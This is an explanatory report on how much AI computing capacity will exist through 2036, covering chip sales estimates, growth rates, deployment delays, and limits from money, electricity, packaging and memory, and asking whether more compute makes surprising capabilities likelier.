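# How much computation AI will have in ten years, and whether it makes surprising capabilities more likely

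## What does the argument claim, and what is being counted?

Modern AI systems do an enormous amount of arithmetic, both to learn from data and later to answer questions, mostly on specialised chips in large data centres. "Compute" can mean either this arithmetic or the capacity to do it. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing two- to threefold a year, and developers have used the extra capacity to build larger models, serve more users and run more experiments. Some forecasters expect this growth to make AI's surprises larger and more sudden by the mid-2030s, because a vast amount of hardware will be available for any new method. Their claim covers the period up to the end of 2036.

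A compact version of the reasoning appears in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay of May 2026. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and the release of ChatGPT. The essay puts most of that delay down to the work of scaling up. A method found in 2030 would escape the wait, since "we've already scaled up". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

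1. The stock of AI chips is large and growing fast.
2. The growth will last about ten years.
3. Developers can turn the resulting operations to a new use.
4. Some capabilities that nobody foresees are waiting for a new method or for more computation.
5. Surprises therefore become more likely, or larger.

The steps need to be tested separately and in order, because each can fail while the others hold. A shortage of electricity or money could end the growth in computation in 2030. Serving paying customers could take up every chip and leave none for a new method. Even if chips were available, the missing capabilities might require something other than more computation, such as experiments in the physical world. And all four premises could be true without any jump in capabilities, if new abilities arrived gradually as the hardware grew.

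In the conclusion, an unforeseen capability is something AI systems become able to do that informed forecasters did not expect by that date. A capability jump is progress that happens in a short time but would have taken years at the previous rate. Either can happen without the other, since steady improvement can produce an ability nobody had thought of, and forecasters can predict a jump.

### The units

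A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), lists a top speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At that speed, an H100 does about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10²³ FLOP. That much computation would take one H100 at top speed about 585 days, or 585 H100s one day.

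An AI chip is one that does a great many of these operations in parallel. Its speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Mustafa Suleyman's *The Exponential Compute Ramp* gives the H100 989 trillion FLOP/s, half of Epoch AI's figure, because his number is for 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI's is for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little of that gain is left for the next ten years.

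Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, so 700,000 of them count as roughly 470,000.

The stock is everything in existence at a given date, while additions are what companies sell or install in a given period. Confusing the two produces bad forecasts. If the stock is 100 chips and companies add 50 a year, the stock grows by 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, even though additions stay constant. The number of chips sold also exceeds the number in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents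 had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were operating, assuming that installation takes three months.

All these figures use peak speed, the maximum on the specification sheet. Real work achieves only a share of it, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 percent, training GPT-3 in a day would take about 1,460 H100s. Peak speed can also be a poor measure of growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold, because newer hardware had also improved in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure.

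The operations are used for both training and inference. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* defines training as changing a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference as using the finished weights to answer a request. A training run uses a large amount of computation once, while inference needs computation continually, and the amount rises with the number of users and how long the model works on each request.

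Algorithmic progress consists of better methods that reach the same result with less computation, so it adds no operations. If methods improve threefold a year, a result that took 27 chips takes one chip three years later. Forecasters often combine this gain with growth in computation into a single figure called effective compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, multiply three yearly rates: 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, and ten years of that trend would mean a factor of ten billion. Hardware and investment alone give 3.75 a year, or about 550,000-fold in a decade. The rest of the projected growth depends on better methods, most of which nobody has found yet.

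That credit may depend on the hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that developers using the most computation became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained far less from the same inventions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that a better method helps equally at every scale, and leaves the alternative for future work. If the gains do depend on scale, the three rates are not independent, and a slowdown in chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

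### Will the operations exist, and will they produce surprises?

The claim that a decade of chip growth makes surprising capabilities more likely conflates two questions that Genewein and colleagues separate: how much compute will exist at what time, and how it will translate into capabilities.

Whether the operations will exist depends on factories, power stations, prices and investors' patience. Forecasters have a decade or more of fairly steady data on this, though they can still be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges exponential growth in the main inputs to be technically feasible until around 2030, and describes experts as divided over what comes after. The argument depends on that growth continuing for about six years beyond 2030.

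Whether these operations will produce surprising capabilities depends on how capability is related to computation, and there is much less evidence about that. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in frontier capabilities as effective compute grows exponentially. The relation is hard to infer from the figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. A new way of training and using models seems to have contributed a good deal to that rise. We also can't tell from the index which new tasks models will be able to do after they gain another 14 points.

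The answer to one question also doesn't settle the other, because the extra computation might bring only small refinements, and a surprising capability might need hardly any of it. In the LessWrong post *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. Few researchers share that guess, but if it is right, the hardware for human-level AI has been on sale for years, and another decade of building data centres would mainly affect how many copies could run once somebody found the method.

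### One larger run, or many more copies and experiments

More hardware can make a single training run larger. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of this decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Finishing it in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would take about 29 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and roughly twenty times the largest known data centre. For a larger run to produce a surprising capability, one developer would have to gather a large part of the world's capacity and use it together for months.

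The largest training run doesn't always grow at the same rate as the total stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains a pause in the growth of training runs and notes that data centre construction continued during it. That left room for a larger run later, and training runs could grow faster than the hardware stock while they catch up.

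More hardware can also allow more copies of existing models to run, and more experiments by the people and programs looking for better models. Neither requires a giant connected machine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They point out that this would not make any single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might achieve what one copy cannot.

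Experiments already take most of the development budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models. More experiments raise the chance of finding a new method, and some methods may prove useful only in large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some algorithms do worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher with a small budget would abandon such an algorithm after the first test.

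It is less clear how far a growing population of AI researchers could drive its own improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the process might fade: one generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, and the gains keep shrinking. The Xerox 914 photocopier technically sped up research on photocopiers, but it did not lead to explosive progress. Whether AI research will follow the same pattern is an open question, and more chips alone do not settle it.

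### Why the argument starts from means

Forecasters can sometimes predict when a particular ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does this for induction heads, small mechanisms inside a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Its method tracks an internal precursor during training and uses it to forecast when the ability will appear, with an error range. The method raised no false alarms on 18 training runs designed so that the ability could never arise. But the researchers already had a definition of the ability, a test for it and a known precursor to look for.

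For a capability that nobody has thought of, all three are missing. A forecaster who could describe it well enough to give it a date would already have foreseen it. The methods that might produce it are hard to foresee for the same reason, and Genewein and colleagues call predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". Surprises about when a capability arrives are easier to study. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score rose from 2 to 25 percent within months of its release. People already knew what the test measured, but the score rose sooner than they expected.

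This is why the argument starts from how much computation people will have and doesn't specify what they will build with it. Kokotajlo's essay is a pure example. In it, he imagines computers becoming a trillion times faster overnight in 2016, so that OpenAI trains its GPT-3 with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and asks what people could build. The exercise helps readers imagine more possibilities, but a trillion is nearly two million times the 550,000-fold growth that ten years of the hardware and investment trends would bring.

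A commenter on Byrnes's post starts from a smaller figure. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 at the time of writing and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then afford to experiment at that scale, and one of them might find a new route to general AI. On these grounds alone, the commenter would put the chance of general AI within ten years no higher than about 25 percent.

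Astral Codex Ten estimates the probability of a major AI advance from elapsed time, without counting chips. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's median remaining lifetime equals the time it has already lasted. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Extending the formula to ten years gives 53 percent, or 38 percent for an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to sixteen years ago. These figures are rough at best, because each is based on a single past interval.

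The two estimates differ on how hardware affects surprises. In the commenter's estimate, cheap computation helps people find the new method, so more of it makes a surprise more likely. The essay assumes that hardware doesn't affect when the method is found, but that more data centre capacity lets developers use it at full scale sooner, which makes the surprise larger.

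## How much AI computing capacity is installed, and how fast is it growing?

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Extrapolating recent growth gives roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Most chip companies don't disclose how many chips they sell, and most buyers don't disclose how many they run, so the best public estimates, including Epoch's, start from the revenue that listed companies have to report.

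### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation in most detail for Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter, split into computing and networking. Epoch AI takes the computing part, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said that the new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70 percent of data centre computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips, and converts that number into H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed.

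Prices are the least certain input. Epoch AI collects them from press reports and analysts, whose figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Some of these figures include the server around the chip. One breakdown puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38 percent above that of the chips alone. But Nvidia earns the difference only when it sells the whole server, and other firms assemble most of the servers.

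The B300, a Blackwell chip that became Nvidia's main product in late 2025, shows how the numbers fit together. These are the entries for the third quarter of 2025 in a table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026:

| B300 sales, July to September 2025 | Central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $43,000 | |
| Chips sold | 541,000 | 461,000 to 638,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.37 million | 1.16 to 1.61 million |

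Revenue of about $23.3 billion corresponds to 541,000 B300 chips at $43,000 each, and each B300 counts as about 2.53 H100s. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price, which Epoch AI's evidence suggests is between $38,000 and $49,000. The same revenue would pay for 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high price. This is one of the more precise estimates in the database. For most of the others, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

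Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The Hopper match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the researchers knew Huang's number when they chose their assumed prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that fixing a bug in the code pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, after which the researchers raised the assumed prices slightly and the estimate returned almost to its previous level.

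The Blackwell estimate, which is about 15 percent too low, is a fairer test. If Huang's counts are right and the missing Blackwells are as fast as a B300, the two errors together make Epoch AI's total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents too low. That is around 5 percent of everything sold by then, and much less than one quarter's growth.

### The weaker data on Google, Amazon and Huawei

Nvidia sold about two-thirds of the new AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The evidence quickly gets weaker for companies that sold less.

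| Chip designer | H100-equivalents sold, fourth quarter of 2025 | What Epoch AI's estimate starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Nvidia's reported computing revenue |
| Google | 976,000 | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom |
| AMD | 226,000 | Data centre revenue, of which AI chips are an estimated share |
| Amazon | 221,000 | One company statement about total deployment |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Outside analysts' counts |

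Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has bought them mainly through Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, about $20 billion in 2025, and estimates that around $12 billion of it came from Google's spending on TPUs. TPU prices aren't public, so Epoch estimates them from each chip's production cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500.

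They also have to guess which generation of TPU Google was buying in each quarter. In January 2026, after talking to experts, they concluded that Google had switched to newer models faster than they had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5 percent but their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent. A TPU v6e has nearly five times the peak speed of the v5e it replaced, so moving the changeover by a few months changes the capacity estimate a lot.

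Epoch AI made a bigger mistake in counting Amazon's chips. Its January 2026 data included about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and it noted that it was relatively confident the true number exceeded 2 million. It had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large Amazon sites held about a million chips, then guessed what share of Amazon's total those sites held. On February 5, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI adopted the lower figure in March, removing about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or just under 4 percent, from its world total.

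Figures for Huawei's computing capacity depend on outside estimates of its chip output, which vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend AI chips, possibly counting only those made entirely in China. The bank research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Epoch AI largely follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because if the Commerce Department's total were right, Huawei's output would be only about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if every chip were its faster model. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which suggests modest numbers of chips per site.

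These errors have little effect on the world total, though they matter much more for questions about China or a single company. Removing every Huawei chip sold in 2025 would lower the total by less than 3 percent. The database also leaves out several smaller chip families, such as those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but Epoch AI believes the omitted chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's capacity.

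### Why the growth estimates differ

Since early 2025, Epoch AI has published growth rates of 2.3-fold, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year. The rates differ mostly because they cover different companies and periods.

Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that the combined speed of all Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 per year since 2019. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Much of the period came before ChatGPT, when AI was a smaller part of Nvidia's business, and the estimate leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design themselves.

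Epoch AI estimated the growth factor of 3.3 a year by fitting a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to the capacity that all major designers sold in each quarter since 2022. The 90 percent interval is 2.7 to 4.1, which means a doubling every six to eight months. Epoch AI presents this as the growth of total computing capacity, but the line is fitted to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in additions to capacity. Sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, which makes growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because these companies made less than a tenth of the world's AI chips at the time.

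The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI in October 2026, is that additions to capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 2023 surge came when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created a rush for chips. These figures are consistent with the longer trend, since one year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year. Because the longer trend includes that one-off surge, 2.5-fold is the better guide to the current growth rate.

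Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but booked no revenue from it in the quarter ending in July 2026, the last in the data.

### How the stock can triple while additions grow more slowly

In 2025 the world's stock of AI chips tripled, according to Epoch AI, while additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. Both can be true, because a surge leaves the existing stock small compared with what companies are adding. Suppose the stock is 50 units, of which 40 arrived in the past year, and additions grow 2.5-fold a year from then on:

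| Year | Additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 3.00-fold |
| 2 | 250 | 400 | 2.67-fold |
| 3 | 625 | 1,025 | 2.56-fold |
| 4 | 1,563 | 2,588 | 2.52-fold |

The stock triples in the first year, even though additions grow by a factor of only 2.5. After that, the stock's growth factor falls every year and approaches 2.5.

The stock of computing capacity is the sum of all past additions. If this year's additions are *A* and they grow by a factor *g* each year, last year's were *A*/*g*, those of the year before were *A*/*g*², and so on. Ignoring retirements, these add up to *A* × *g*/(*g* − 1). The stock is therefore a fixed multiple of the latest year's additions, so both grow at the same rate. With *g* at 2.5, the multiple is about 1.67, which means about 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity would be less than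 a year old.

The real figures seem to be converging in the same way. Capacity tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's most recent comparison, from November 2026, shows peak capacity growing 2.6-fold over a year. If the stock tripled every year for ten years, it would grow about 59,000-fold. If it instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which additions are now growing, it would grow about 9,500-fold, or roughly a sixth as much. Both projections assume that the growth rate holds for the full decade, which it may not.

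### The total in 2026

Published totals for the world's stock of AI computing capacity rose by about a third between January and May 2026, but much of the increase comes from counting another quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, 2026. The Nvidia data then ended in October 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 17.1 million in the spring, and Epoch AI's May newsletter gave 20 million, which covers all of 2025. Epoch AI also revised its estimates for individual companies, raising the total in late January with a higher figure for Google and reducing it in March with a lower one for Amazon.

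AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies around 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, counting any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI's later figures are similar, implying about 12 million sold by the end of June that year.

Any total for 2026 is an extrapolation. The sales in Voronoi's chart add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, companies sold around 13 million in the first half of 2026, bringing the installed stock from 20 million in December 2025 to 33 million. Sales for the full year would be about 33 million, for a total of 53 million in December. Multiplying the December 2025 stock by 2.6, the latest yearly growth, gives 52 million. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic. In May, Epoch AI inferred from companies'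 spending that capacity would grow two- to threefold over the year, which implies a total of 40 to 60 million.

Individual companies grow much less smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip became about a fifth faster. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, during its third fiscal quarter. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, in which the average TPU shipped now counts as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the previous top model.

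Google's additions doubled in one quarter, but only after a flat stretch. They were 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and about the same in the second quarter of 2026. Measured from the last quarter of 2025, the doubling took roughly nine months, which is the pace of the industry as a whole. By comparison, doubling every quarter would mean sixteenfold growth in a year.

### How many of the chips are running?

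All these totals count chips sold or delivered, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. If the delay is two quarters, the estimate falls to about 12 million.

The evidence for these delays is thin. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it reported that installation took only weeks. The delay after a sale can be longer, because Nvidia can book the sale before a company like CoreWeave receives anything, for instance when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer. The newest chips have also been harder to install. Alderson, in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, describes widespread reports of overheating and leaks in the liquid cooling that Nvidia's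 GB200 systems need and earlier generations did not, along with a shortage of electrical power at data centres. He estimates that a finished chip takes at least about a month to start working, even in ideal conditions.

Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticizing the AI industry, makes the stronger claim that many of the chips are sitting in warehouses. In one sense, ordinary delays already imply this. When cumulative sales triple in a year, the latest quarter accounts for about 24 percent of all sales to date, and the latest two quarters for about 42 percent. Even a healthy industry growing this fast would therefore have millions of chips in transit or waiting for installation at any moment. Epoch AI's figures imply that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were in that position at the end of 2025. Zitron's claim is notable only if chips stay there much longer than six months.

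A long wait would probably not mean that buyers had ordered more chips than they could use. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and Amazon described its Trainium2 chips as fully subscribed. Companies with idle chips ready to run would have rented them out at those prices.

A shortage of power is harder to rule out, because it would both leave chips in storage and raise the price of renting chips. The chips in Epoch AI's first published total would draw more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips. Tracking individual sites is the most direct way to find out whether that power is available. By September 2026, Epoch AI's survey of data centres covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing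 capacity. That share is hard to reconcile with most chips never leaving storage, but more than half of the capacity has not been located, and some of it could be waiting for a grid connection.

On balance, the evidence suggests that chips wait several months before they start running, rather than sitting unused permanently. A constant delay matters little for the argument about the 2030s. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the delay is six months, the total number of chips sold is about 1.6 times the number operating, but both grow at the same rate. A lengthening delay would matter more, because the number operating would then grow more slowly than the number sold.

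Epoch AI's totals also don't subtract chips that have gone out of use, which it estimates typically happens after three to six years. The omission hardly matters at present, because so little of the capacity is old. The 2022 sales in its database add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so if all of those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the total would have fallen by 1.4 percent. Nvidia's Volta chips, which date from 2017, went from supplying about 95 percent of the total computing speed of Nvidia's chips in mid-2020 to 2 percent at the end of 2024.

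If sales stopped growing, retirements would matter far more. With chips that last five years, the number of installed chips would level off at five years' worth of sales, and each new chip would then only replace an old one. Computing capacity could still grow if the new chips were faster.

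## What could slow the growth before 2036?

The world's AI computing capacity grows mainly because companies spend more on hardware each year and each dollar buys more computing speed. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capital spending, or capex, has grown 70 percent a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. The computing speed each dollar buys has grown by about 30 percent a year. Multiplying the two rates (1.7 × 1.3) gives growth of about 2.2 times a year, which is the reasoning behind Epoch AI's forecast of two- to threefold growth in 2026.

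Additions have recently grown a little faster than that, at 2.5-fold a year. One likely reason is that companies have moved more of their budgets into AI hardware. AI 2027 put AI servers at 33 percent of Amazon's capital spending in 2024 and projected 48 percent for 2025. This shift can raise growth for only a few years, because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

AI 2027 gets nearly the same growth rate from physical quantities. It expects the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year and the speed per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold, which multiply to about 2.2-fold. If factories can't make enough chips to match the higher spending, prices will rise and a dollar will buy less computing than the trend predicts.

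Electricity use grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Leading AI chips have become about 40 percent more efficient each year. If computing capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, power demand therefore grows about 1.6-fold (2.2 divided by 1.4). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects the same rate for AI's total energy demand. The gap was similar at OpenAI, where data centre power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while computing capacity grew about fourfold a year.

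If spending stopped rising, the computing power added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.3-fold a year. Growth in the total stock would slow more gradually. From 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 33 million added that year, the stock would grow about 80 percent in the first year of flat spending and 58 percent in the second.

### Money

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to invest a trillion dollars in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development.

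Not all of this money goes to AI. For example, only about 65 percent of Amazon's third-quarter spending was for its cloud business. But many other companies also build data centres. The research firm Dell'Oro estimates industry-wide data centre investment at $726 billion in 2025 and expects it to pass $1 trillion in 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). A year earlier, Dell'Oro had expected investment to reach that level in 2029.

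The companies are running out of cash to pay for this growth themselves. Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Operating cash flow was growing 23 percent a year and cash capital spending 70 percent. If both trends continued, the group's spending would overtake its cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

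In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. Google's shortfall was partly due to a European Commission fine and a large inventory bill, so its underlying position was somewhat better than the shortfall suggests. Over twelve months, the cash left over at Fitzgerald's four companies fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

Companies that want to keep going have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon sold bonds. If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover about 28 percent of capital spending one year after the crossing, 48 percent after two years and 62 percent after three. Lenders might well accept 28 percent. All five companies are increasingly profitable, and Amazon's chief executive,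 Andy Jassy, told investors in October, "We can fund this plan." But a company that borrows most of its investment budget every year can keep spending at that rate only while its lenders stay confident.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from 2025, examines what happens when funding stops growing. It tracks the largest systems for training a single model. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips, and the essay projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in speed in four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such a system rises about 2.35-fold a year, from roughly $25 billion at Abilene to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

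According to the essay, the 2028 system is barely affordable, and the 2030 system is out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stopped rising, computation would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4-fold a year. These training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

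One commenter objected that chip designers' profit margins would shrink once spending levelled off, making the same hardware cheaper. According to a reply, even if margins made up 60 percent of a system's cost and disappeared, the saving would happen only once and would bring the 2050 date forward by 2.8 years. The commenter also expected chip factories to keep expanding, and estimated long-run growth at 1.56-fold a year (1.3 from production times 1.2 from better chips).

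### Electric power

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on AI training through 2030 concluded that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chip production. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 did, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power. That is about 6 gigawatts, several times what an aluminium smelter uses. Power would grow less than computation because chips would be four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and training runs would last three times as long.

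To see whether one company could get that much, the study started from the roughly 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15 percent a year would raise this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary internet and business computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI, ten times as much as AI had at the end of 2023. The best-supplied developer might control a third of the AI share and use 80 percent of that, about 8 gigawatts, for one training run. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

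AI companies have been getting power faster than this. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, some outside forecasts had OpenAI and Anthropic each reaching 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Their combined power would be more than a third of what the 2024 study projected for all AI in the United States in 2030, although some of that power may be in other countries.

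Developers may be able to overcome the power limit, mainly because electricity is cheap compared with chips. The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power a training run's chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. A developer that can't get a grid connection can therefore afford to build its own gas plant, or solar panels with batteries. The study estimated that a rapid expansion of this kind would take three to five years from the decision to build. Developers won't be able to buy much of the power they need from existing plants, since only about 27 plants in the country exceed 2.5 gigawatts and most of their output is probably already under contract.

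Splitting a training run between several sites also helps, and developers have already done it. The run needs about as much electricity in total, but each site can draw on a different part of the grid, so no single place has to supply 6 gigawatts.

### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die, memory and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips can be made. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and deliver it fast enough to keep the die running. Packaging connects the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

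Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of AI chip components the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes when each component was scarce.

| Part | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | When it limited production |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
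| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | Since 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Advanced logic | About 12% | Likely to tighten in the next few years |

The packaging shortage shows how quickly an industry can add capacity when customers are willing to pay. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many.

Memory has been harder to expand. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them. The four designers got a one-time increase in supply when US export rules closed off most sales to China, where Samsung alone had shipped about 7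 million memory stacks in December 2024.

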